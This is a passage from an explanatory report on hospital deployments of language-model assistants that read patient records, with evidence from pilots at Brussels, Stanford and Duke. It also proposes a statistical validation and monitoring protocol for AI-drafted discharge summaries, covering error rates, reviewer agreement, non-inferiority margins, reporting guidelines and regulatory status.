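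People mostly asked for specific facts (36.8% of conversations), summaries (26.5%) and help with writing notes (20.7%). Decision support made up 11.0%, whereas a quarter of the pilot's conversations had been about possible diagnoses. In one of those pilot conversations, a doctor asked what could explain a patient's low oxygen level, and the model's suggestions included tuberculosis, which the team had not considered. The doctor wrote that they would rule it out. The log is not enough to determine whether the suggestion helped the patient or only led to an unnecessary test.

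Users rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%) in the pilot but fewer than 1% after the launch, when the hospital received only 190 ratings. The lack of ratings therefore doesn't show that the answers were good, and the ratings that users did give can be misleading. One doctor in the pilot gave a thumbs-up to an answer while commenting that it had misreported which eye muscles a surgeon had operated on. Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals can't rely on users to report problems, and suggest reviewing a sample of conversations or having a second model look for unsafe answers. They chose not to measure time savings or patient outcomes, which would have required a controlled study.

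### Assistants at Stanford and Duke

Two American university health systems have built similar tools. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) describe Stanford's ChatEHR in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, and Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe Duke's Scout in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*.

| Assistant | Period | Users | Recorded use | Most common task |
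|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | May to October 2025 | 1,028 | 14,910 conversations | Finding specific facts |
| ChatEHR | First 3 months from September 2025 | 1,075 | 23,000 sessions | Summaries |
| Scout | September 2025 to August 2026 | 2,635 | 80,465 tasks | Summaries |

Two-thirds of Scout's users joined in the last 29 days, after Duke opened it to 8,306 clinicians, who first had to take an 11-minute course. Many people clearly wanted to try it, but it is too early to say how many will keep using it, because the published return rates cover only people who started before the launch. Of those, 59.8% used Scout again the next month and 45.9% were using it six months later. Many of these early users had long worked with the team that built Scout or had heard about it from colleagues. The heaviest fifth of users accounted for 59% of the tasks.

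A randomised crossover trial of Scout at Duke provides better evidence than Duke's logs. In the trial, which Gao, Ratliff and colleagues ran in late 2025, Scout cut clinicians' time per task by 37.6%, and its answers met the preset standard for accuracy. Reviewers checked 187 of its claims and found none fabricated, though the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 2%. Yeh and colleagues say the effects on safety and quality of care are still unknown.

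Software can also change after a trial. Searching a patient's whole history with Scout cost a median of $1.51, compared with 13 cents for the last 30 days. Because of this difference, Duke had replaced the "all time" option with a two-year window by July 2026. Users can still search further back by typing in the dates. But if a doctor accepted the two-year window for Ruth Doyle, they would miss her 2019 rash, and the log would still record the task as completed.

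While testing a prompt for discharge summaries, clinicians at Duke found that the model also sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them together. If Ruth Doyle's notes said that her metformin had gone from 500 mg to 1,000 mg, this error would produce a dose of 1,500 mg, with correct citations for both original figures. Only reviewers who knew how clinicians write about doses could spot the mistake. Duke now instructs Scout to copy medication details word for word. The team found the error before any affected text entered a patient's chart, but the team has no complete record of incidents, so nobody can calculate how often Scout makes errors in use.

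ChatEHR's team estimates an error rate by breaking summaries into single statements and checking each one against the record. Shah and colleagues report an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary, an inaccuracy being a statement that contradicts the record. Their estimate of $6 million in first-year savings is weaker because, for the chat interface, they multiplied the number of users by minutes saved and median pay, and a separate Stanford pilot found that clinicians can badly misjudge how many minutes they save.

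### Drafted discharge summaries at Stanford

That pilot took place on one inpatient unit over 10 weeks in 2025. Each night a system using Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a hospital-course summary from the patient's admission history and daily notes, and emailed it to the unit's 11 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in inpatient care). They could use, edit or ignore it. According to *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes of AI-Generated Hospital Course Summaries* (2026), they used some of the generated text at 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

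The doctors gave feedback on 100 unedited drafts and judged that 88 had no potential for harm. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, although TechTarget reports that two independent investigators decided it posed no risk. The sample probably favours the software, because it includes 88 of the 219 drafts that doctors used and only 12 of the 165 that they didn't. If six of the 12 drafts not rated harmless came from the unused group, half of the unused drafts in the sample would carry some risk. Applying each group's rate to all 384 discharges would then put the share of harmless drafts at about 75%.

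The doctors noted omissions in 25 drafts, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. These figures look much better than ChatEHR's, but the two tools do different jobs. An automatic check can also raise false alarms, and doctors rating drafts during a working day probably overlook errors that a statement-by-statement check would find.

Median time on a discharge summary fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, but only seven doctors had matching data from before the pilot, so the difference could easily be chance. More than 65% of the doctors believed they had saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at more than 15 minutes per summary, which is longer than a summary typically took them before the pilot. They may have been counting time spent reading the chart, which the measure may not have captured. *The Daily Dose* (2026), on daily summaries for radiation oncologists, also found that perceived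 savings did not always mean less time reviewing charts.

Average work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a four-point scale, though it rose for two of the ten doctors who answered. The average drop is larger than either scribe achieved against a control group at UCLA, but Stanford had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the drop the drafts caused. According to epocrates, the researchers warn that the benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by pressing doctors to see more patients.

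### The Dutch pilot

Many of the researchers who ran the blinded comparison in Groningen have since studied drafts in live use. In *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026) followed 21 residents and four physician assistants for nine weeks, during which the software generated 379 drafts.

Users copied text from the draft in 58.5% of admissions, but the researchers could identify the model's text in only 29.1% of the final letters. Users may have rewritten what they copied, or pasted it in and then deleted it. Whether adoption was "high", as the paper's title describes it, depends on how it is measured, because the first figure is about twice the second.

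The time savings are self-reported. In the survey, 86.9% of users said they spent less time on documentation, but only 60.9% said their administrative workload had fallen. Nadalini and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a good way to measure the time.

### How few studies a review found

*Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, the 2025 systematic review, found four eligible studies among 334 search results. Only two of the four involved work on patient records or messages. One was Garcia and colleagues' pilot of drafted replies to patients. The other tested data extraction with a small model, which cut transcription time by 80.7% but was only 77% accurate on free text. The reviewers judged the second study to be at high risk of bias.

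The other two studies measured effects on patients. In one, a trial with 2,164 outpatients, reception nurses who worked with a chatbot handled fewer repeated questions (3.2% vs. 14.4%). In the other, people in group therapy who used a GPT-4 tool were less likely to drop out than those who used ordinary worksheets. Neither result is evidence for or against buying an assistant that reads charts.

The search probably missed some deployments because it required phrases such as "original research" or "observational study". It also ended before the Brussels, Stanford and Duke assistants went into wide use. But the reviewers' complaint that hospitals rarely monitor tools after launch applies to much of the newer work too.

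### ChatGPT connected to Epic

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that hospitals could connect their Epic records to ChatGPT for Healthcare. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, and ChatGPT answers from the chart and points to the supporting entries. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the connection is read-only, so it can't place orders or change the record, and clinicians remain responsible for checking the chart. The seven launch partners include HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and UCSF.

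OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated 99.1% of answers safe, based on 4,363 ratings across 27 uses. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the lowest figure was for reviewing medication history and safety, the kind of question that should bring up Ruth Doyle's rash. Answers were rated safe in 97.9% of those 284 tasks, which leaves about six unsafe answers. At the same rate, a hospital whose staff asked 1,000 such questions a day would receive about 21 unsafe answers.

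The announcement does not define "safe", state whether the charts belonged to real patients, or describe how the physicians checked for omissions. It cites no study of clinicians using the connection in care. In it, the head of UCSF Health says his staff are still validating the software in practice. Epic's involvement does not validate the connection either, since Epic has pointed out that OpenAI used freely available interfaces to Epic's system.

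A read-only tool that cites its sources is less risky than one that places orders, and partner hospitals can run their own tests before using it widely. But these tools have become available well before much evidence on them has been published. Duke's experience suggests that the delay needed to produce evidence would be tolerable, because Scout went from the start of its randomised trial to system-wide use in ten months.

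### How many hospitals use such tools

No survey counts record assistants separately. In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 US hospitals had generative AI built into their record system, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. If all the hospitals planning to add it did so, the share would have reached 56% in 2025. These figures presumably include scribes and drafted replies, so fewer hospitals would have had a record assistant.

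Other surveys report higher adoption because they count more kinds of software. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports that 75% of health systems have at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025, but the figures come from a market research firm's poll of 120 systems. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, a category that includes older tools such as readmission scores.

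Counting the health systems that offer an assistant also overstates how much clinicians use it. Abridge, the company whose scribe Wisconsin tested, is offering a chart-connected assistant across more than 300 health systems (Pennic, *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems*, 2026). At Duke, only about a quarter of eligible clinicians had used Scout four weeks after the launch. Hospital surveys, however, miss tools that clinicians find for themselves. OpenEvidence, a separate platform for clinical questions, had 703,265 monthly users in June 2026 (Harvard Medical School, *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 2026). That study describes who used the platform and for what, but does not measure effects on patients.

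### Volunteers, keen hospitals and home-grown tools

The published deployments come from hospitals that wanted the technology. Saint-Luc spent $400,000 on a server, which it also uses for other projects, and Stanford and Duke have their own development teams. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that adoption in the 2024 survey varied by hospital type and record vendor. More cautious hospitals appear less often in the research. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, is holding off on 50 of Epic's AI features and plans to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*). Its doctors might use an assistant less than Duke's volunteers did, or check it more carefully.

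Three of the teams described here evaluated tools they had built themselves. They know where their tools are likely to fail, which probably helped Duke find the dosing error. But they also choose which tasks to test and how to describe the results. Stanford University (2026) says its findings showed the generated summaries were safe, although doctors had rated only 100 of the 1,274 drafts. An outside team could test that claim by reviewing a random sample of drafts, including those nobody used.

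A single safety score for a general assistant would be hard to interpret, even if outsiders produced it, because accuracy depends on the task. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* reports that one system's drafts averaged 4.73 for safety on emergency discharge summaries and 3.88 on assessments before anaesthesia. Raters thought 16.5% of the anaesthesia drafts would negatively influence decisions. A general assistant handles far more than two tasks, and users keep adding new ones. By August 2026, Duke's staff had saved 752 prompts for reuse, only two of which had passed the review Duke requires for use across the health system.

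## What a validation protocol needs and what studies leave out

Before staff start using a tool, a hospital needs a protocol that states what it will measure to judge the tool's safety and which results would make it stop using the tool. Few research teams publish one. *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 464 studies that ran language models on non-public patient data. Of these studies, 97.2% had not registered a plan, 93.8% did not mention following a reporting guideline, 81.3% used data from a single centre, and 88.1% used only stored data.

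Suppose a hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year wants to test a tool that drafts discharge summaries. The protocol below uses example thresholds and case numbers, which another hospital might reasonably set differently.

### Intended use and a fixed version

The protocol starts with the intended use. Here, the tool drafts the hospital course and follow-up list for adults leaving the medical wards. The doctor who treated the patient edits and signs the draft, and the GP acts on it. Using the tool on a children's ward would require a separate test. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, also ask teams to explain how the tool should handle poor or missing input, such as a record without the last two days of notes.

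Next, the hospital keeps constant everything that could change the output: the model version, the prompt, the temperature (a setting that controls how random the wording is), the rules for choosing which notes the model receives, and any content filter. McKinney and colleagues recommend using a locked model version rather than one the supplier keeps updating, and starting a fresh request for each case so that text from one patient's record can't influence the next summary. The team should also generate summaries for a few dozen of the cases several times to see how much the output varies.

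The protocol must also state where patient data go. Of the studies Zhong and colleagues reviewed, 40.5% did not report whether the model ran on the hospital's own computers or on an outside service, and 38.4% did not report whether effective measures were in place to protect patient information.

### Reference standard and reviewers

A discharge summary has no single correct wording, but the GP needs certain facts from it. So before seeing any summary, two clinicians read each record and list those facts. For Ruth Doyle, the list would include pneumonia, the date doxycycline ends, the amoxicillin rash, her current metformin dose and any result still pending. Reviewers then check each summary for the listed facts and for statements the record doesn't support.

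The cases should be consecutive discharges, because a team that picks its own cases tends to pick straightforward ones. The model should receive only notes that existed when the doctor would have started writing the discharge summary.

The team also needs to define an error before counting any. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. That range is partly due to differences in models and tasks, and probably also to different definitions. This hospital grades errors as either important, meaning the GP would have to correct or chase them up, or dangerous, meaning they could cause death or lasting harm if nobody noticed them.

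Two reviewers grade every summary without knowing who wrote it, and at least one of them is a GP. The percentage of summaries on which they agree can be misleading when errors are uncommon. Suppose each reviewer finds an important error in 16 of 200 summaries, and they pick the same summary eight times. They agree on 184 of the 200, or 92%. But two people who each flagged 8% of summaries at random would agree 85.3% of the time (0.08² + 0.92²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

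kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.920 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.46, the reviewers need clearer definitions and more practice before the test begins, and a third reviewer to settle disagreements during it. Many teams don't report agreement. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wu, 2026) covers 157 studies of medical systems that look up documents before answering. People rated the output in 94 of these studies, but only 26 of the 94 reported how well the raters agreed.

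### How many summaries to review

Dangerous errors should be very rare, so a small test will often find none even if the tool isn't safe enough. If the true rate is p, the chance that n summaries all turn out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

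| Summaries reviewed, none with a dangerous error | Highest rate still plausible | Dangerous summaries a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

Even if a sample of 100 summaries contains no dangerous ones, this hospital could still produce 600 dangerous summaries a year. In Zhong and colleagues' review, 36.5% of the studies that reported a patient count had fewer than 100 patients.

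If reviewers find one dangerous error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the hospital would need about 4,700 summaries to rule out a rate above 0.1%. Generating three summaries for each of the same 1,000 stays does not provide 3,000 independent cases, because a record that leads to an error once will probably lead to one again.

If two reviewers each spend 15 minutes per summary, reviewing 3,000 summaries takes 1,500 hours in total. Few hospitals could spare that much time before launch, so this protocol spreads the reviews over several stages.

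### A non-inferiority margin

Important errors are common enough that their rate in the model's drafts can be compared with the rate in doctors' own summaries. Because the drafts might save time, the model doesn't have to make fewer of these errors than doctors do, but the hospital needs to know that it isn't much worse. A non-inferiority margin is the largest increase in errors that the hospital would accept, and the model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below that margin.

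A protocol should set a margin for how much worse than doctors a model may score before anyone sees the results. Without a margin, a team can describe the same results in two ways, and a team that sets one afterwards can choose whichever gives the answer it wants. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, from 2024, reports mean safety ratings of 4.06 out of 5 for a model's notes and 4.50 for doctors' notes. The paper calls the quality scores comparable in range and also reports that the model's were lower. If the 150 ratings in each group were independent, the true gap in safety would plausibly lie between 0.28 and 0.60 points. The model would pass with a margin of 0.75 points, the result would be inconclusive with 0.5, and the model would be clearly inferior with 0.25.

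The margin also determines the sample size. With a 2.5% risk of passing a model that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that deserves to pass, the approximate number of summaries needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (margin − true difference)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates of the doctors and the model. If both are 10% and the margin is 5 percentage points, n is about 565. Halving the margin to 2.5 points raises n to about 2,260. If the model's true rate is 12%, which is still inside the 5-point margin, the hospital would need about 1,700 summaries in each group to show it.

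At 20,000 discharges a year, a margin of five percentage points permits up to 1,000 additional summaries with an important error. The hospital should also set the margin on errors rather than on an overall rating, because in the UCSF comparison of inpatient summaries, overall quality was almost equal even though the model made 60% more errors.

### Patient groups and a second hospital

McKinney and colleagues recommend deciding in advance to report results by age group, sex, race and ethnicity. For discharge summaries, a hospital could also report results for patients who needed an interpreter and those who stayed more than two weeks, since their records are likely to be harder to summarise. The 3/n rule applies to each group separately. If 10% of patients needed an interpreter, 3,000 summaries with no dangerous errors would include only 300 of theirs, and the error rate in that group could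 still be as high as 1%. The hospital can review a larger proportion of this group's summaries than of other patients', as long as it reweights the results when it calculates the overall rate.

A second hospital then runs the same frozen version on its own records. Its staff should have had no part in writing the prompt, and nobody should adjust the prompt to the new notes until the first results are available. If the tool fails there, the original hospital can still use it, but neither it nor the supplier should advertise the tool as generally valid.

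### From a silent run to a live comparison

In the silent run, the tool drafts a summary for each patient due for discharge. Unlike a test on stored records, this can show whether live notes arrive in time, how often the content filter blocks a record, and how many patients go home before the draft is ready. A pharmacist can also ask some patients which drugs they actually take, which would expose errors already in the record, such as Ruth Doyle's old metformin dose.

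A few doctors then use the drafts in care. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) treats this stage as a time to study safety and how people work with the software. The guideline makes a control group optional because such studies are usually too small to compare results reliably. The study team may also change the tool, provided it reports the changes, so that the later comparison can test a settled version.

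That comparison randomly assigns doctors to work with or without the drafts. Its main outcome should be the number of important errors in the signed summaries, because doctors miss some errors in the drafts they edit. Summaries signed by the same doctor tend to resemble one another, so each one adds less information than an independent case would. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (summaries per doctor − 1) × correlation within doctors

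With 20 summaries per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 1,100 summaries instead of 565, written by 55 doctors.

| Stage | Model's drafts reviewed | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records, own hospital | 600 | The interval for important errors crosses the margin |
| Stored records, second hospital | 300 | Errors are clearly more common than at home |
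| Silent run | 500 | More than 2% of stays get no draft or an incomplete record |
| Small live stage | 100 | A doctor signs a summary with a dangerous error |
| Randomised comparison | 1,100 | Signed summaries exceed the margin |
| First four months of routine use | 400 | Any dangerous error, until the team has found its cause |

The drafts total 3,000. If none contains a dangerous error and the version hasn't changed, the hospital can rule out a dangerous-error rate above about 0.1% by the end of the fourth month. Doctors check the drafts throughout the live stages, which gives patients some protection while the evidence is incomplete.

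### Monitoring and model updates

After launch, reviewers grade 100 randomly chosen drafts a month, including ones that doctors ignored. If a new fault affected 1% of drafts, a month's sample would have only about a 63% chance of including one. The hospital should therefore also track simple counts across all drafts, such as how many are blank and how many lack an allergy line.

The protocol states in advance what each kind of change requires:

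- After a change to the prompt or to the format of the notes, the team reruns 300 stored stays.
- After a change of model, it reruns those stays, reviews 300 recent ones and repeats the silent run for a week.
- If the hospital wants to use the tool for different patients, or to send summaries that no doctor has signed, it starts again from the first stage.

Running both versions on the same stays makes the retest more informative. Suppose the old version alone makes an important error in four of the 300 stays, and the new version alone makes one in 14. McNemar's test leaves out the stays where both versions made an important error or neither did. It then gives the probability that a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur by chance. Here that is about 3%, so the hospital should hold the update back. It can do this only if its contract requires the supplier to announce changes and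 keep the old version running during the retest.

### When a language model can be the grader

A second language model can grade drafts much faster than doctors can. It is best suited to narrow questions with an answer in the text, such as whether the record supports a given statement. Deciding which omissions matter to a GP takes more judgement, so people should do that and make the final decision on whether to launch.

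A hospital should keep the same grader and grading prompt throughout the study. The grader should also come from a different model family than the tool, because models can be strongly biased toward output from their own family, as McKinney and colleagues warn. In Wu's review, 41 studies used a model as a grader, and only 15 reported any measure to control bias.

To check the grading model, doctors and the model first grade the same few hundred drafts. The doctors' agreement with each other is the baseline. If two doctors reach a kappa of only 0.46, a model that agrees with each of them as well as they agree with each other is performing about as well as can be expected, but that level of agreement may still be too low.

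The hospital also needs to know what share of errors the grader misses. It can estimate this by planting errors, for example by deleting the amoxicillin rash from 50 drafts and changing a dose in another 50. If the grader catches 80 of the 100, it would miss about a fifth of dangerous errors, so finding none in 3,000 drafts limits their rate to 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or 0.125%, instead of 0.1%. Real errors are probably harder to catch than planted ones, so doctors should also read a random sample of the drafts the grader passed.

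### Faults that an end-to-end score hides

When a tool retrieves passages from the record, an end-to-end score measures only the final text, so it can't show which part of the system failed or whether the system failed on important cases.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, ten have a drug allergy that appears only in an old letter, and the other 90 have no allergy. If a tool's search never opens old letters and its model always writes "no known allergies", the allergy line is correct for 90% of patients. A tool that found all ten letters but misread every one would also score 90%. A separate test of the search would show that the first tool found none of the letters and needs a better search, while the second found them all and needs a better model or prompt.

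Wu reports that only 47 of the 157 studies (29.9%) tested retrieval separately. Forty-one checked whether the output was faithful to the retrieved text, and 22 did so in fine detail. Only 17 (10.8%) tested a system prospectively, in deployment or in a workflow. More than half of the studies involved answering clinical questions, often from guidelines or research papers, so the figures apply more to medical retrieval in general than to tools that search a patient's record. They also depend on what each team reported, and some teams may have run checks they left out.

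For the discharge tool, reviewers should mark the passages that each summary needs and count how many the search returns. They should then check whether each citation supports its sentence. Some test records should contain a conflict, such as metformin at 500 mg in one note and 1,000 mg in another, because a tool can cite a real passage correctly and still give the wrong current dose.

### What reporting guidelines require

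Four reporting guidelines cover different types of study. TRIPOD-LLM is for studies that develop, adjust or evaluate a language model. DECIDE-AI, by Vasey and colleagues, is for studies of early, small-scale use in care. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) sets out CHART, which is for tests of chatbots that summarise medical evidence or give health advice.

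| Guideline | Size | What a report has to include, among other items |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | 19 items, 50 subitems | Model version, dates of the data, how the team wrote the prompt, assessors' qualifications and agreement |
| DECIDE-AI | 17 AI-specific items, 10 general ones | Intended users, place in the care pathway, safety, human factors |
| CONSORT-AI | 14 additions to a trial report | Algorithm version, handling of poor input, how output affected decisions, analysis of errors |
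| CHART | 12 items, 39 subitems | Model identity, prompts, dates and places of the queries, reference standard, sample size |

The discharge tool would need TRIPOD-LLM for the stage that uses stored records, DECIDE-AI for the small live stage and CONSORT-AI for the randomised comparison. CHART would not apply to that comparison because it excludes randomised trials and studies that follow patients over time.

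Following a guideline helps readers see a study's weaknesses but doesn't make the study sound. Gallifant and colleagues say their checklist does not appraise quality, and Vasey and colleagues say the same of theirs. A team could test a tool on 20 hand-picked stays, have its developer grade its output unblinded, and satisfy the relevant items by disclosing all of this. Vasey and colleagues even accept a statement that the team didn't study something, such as how users' performance changed with experience, if it gives a reason.

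*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and found that many left out details of their data and prompts, and that few discussed fairness or practical deployment. Bin Tareaf and colleagues note that all four guidelines already require authors to identify the model, and think journals could fix failures to do so by enforcing the rule at submission.

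### Which uses count as medical devices

Whether a tool is a medical device depends more on what the manufacturer says the software is for than on the technology. If it is one, the manufacturer generally has to produce evidence of safety and performance; otherwise, that work falls largely to the hospital.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including billing software and some decision-support software. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the decision-support exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying primarily on the software.

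Drug allergy alerts usually meet the condition on supporting recommendations, according to CITI Program, a research-training organisation, so a warning about Ruth Doyle's amoxicillin could well be exempt. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* explains that a long-term estimate of heart risk from established data can also be exempt, but a prediction of an imminent event makes the software a device. Under its 2026 guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation where only one option is "clinically appropriate", but Arnold & Porter's *FDA cuts red tape on clinical decision support software* (2026) notes that the agency did not define the phrase.

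The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Rule 11 puts software that informs such decisions in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. Software that only stores or transmits records, or runs simple searches on them, is not a device. Great Britain's 2002 regulations use a similar test of medical purpose, but have put much stand-alone software in the lowest class, for which manufacturers can declare conformity themselves. NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes says that summarising with generative AI probably makes a product a device, while plain transcription probably doesn't.

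| Use | Probable status in the US | Probable status in the EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition and information extraction | Not a device if it only organises the record | Not a device unless the output is meant to guide a patient's care |
| Summarisation | Depends on whether the summary is meant to guide care | Depends on purpose; likely a device under NHS England's guidance |
| Decision support | Exempt if it meets all the conditions, otherwise a device | Usually a device |
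| Coding for billing | Not a device | Not a device |
| Patient communication | Depends on content; the decision-support exemption doesn't cover advice sent straight to patients | A device if it is meant to give individual medical advice |
| Research data extraction | Not a device | Not a device |

A tool's regulatory classification can hide borderline cases. The Groningen team considered its message-drafting tool outside the EU rules, yet one of the tool's drafts advised a patient when to send a stool sample.

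The US approach may change. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on regulating devices that use generative AI, covering risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. One idea is to require some devices to demonstrate competence in their clinical task, much as a clinician would (PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026)). The agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

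### Can trials keep up with the models?

One objection to a protocol like this one is that the model will be out of date before the hospital finishes. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that new models replace old ones every six to nine months, while a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication. The age of the models in published trials gives the objection some support. Applied strictly, the 3/n rule worsens the problem, because each new version would reset the count of clean summaries to zero and no hospital would reach 3,000.

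A trial can test a way of working, in which a model drafts, a doctor edits and the hospital audits, rather than one fixed model. The protocol then specifies when a new model may replace the old one. This is a good approach if the team compares doctors with and without drafts throughout, records which version wrote each draft and retests before every change. Otherwise, a good average could hide poor results from a version used only in the last two months. Vasey and colleagues note that changes during a comparative trial are questionable unless the protocol provides for them.

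Accuracy figures go out of date quickly when models change. Findings about how people use the models may last longer, but that behavior can change too. If a newer model makes a tenth as many errors, doctors may check its drafts less carefully and miss a larger share of the errors that remain. A retest on stored records would measure the drop in model errors but not the change in doctors' checking, so a hospital that changes models should also keep auditing signed summaries.

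Most hospitals can't train everyone at once, so they can stage the rollout, randomising the order in which wards get the tool and collecting comparative data as they expand, as Wisconsin did with its scribe. This delays access for some staff by weeks rather than years. A staged rollout works less well for detecting rare harms, which may require more patients than one hospital treats, so several hospitals would have to pool their audits.

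The evidence required can also be proportionate to a tool's risk. The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, which represents businesses, supports the idea but wants the FDA to refine it, and the American Medical Association (AMA) has also called for risk-based oversight. By those criteria, a program that fills in a research dataset might need only a chart audit, while one that changed prescriptions by itself would need a randomised trial.

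The independence of a drafting tool is hard to judge because a clinician approves every draft but may miss errors in it. In the paediatric trial, doctors left most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations in the documents they approved, so the software was acting almost alone for that kind of error. A supplier can still describe its tool as low in independence because of the approval step, but a hospital can check how many errors get through by comparing drafts with signed versions during the small live stage, and ask for stronger evidence if many do.
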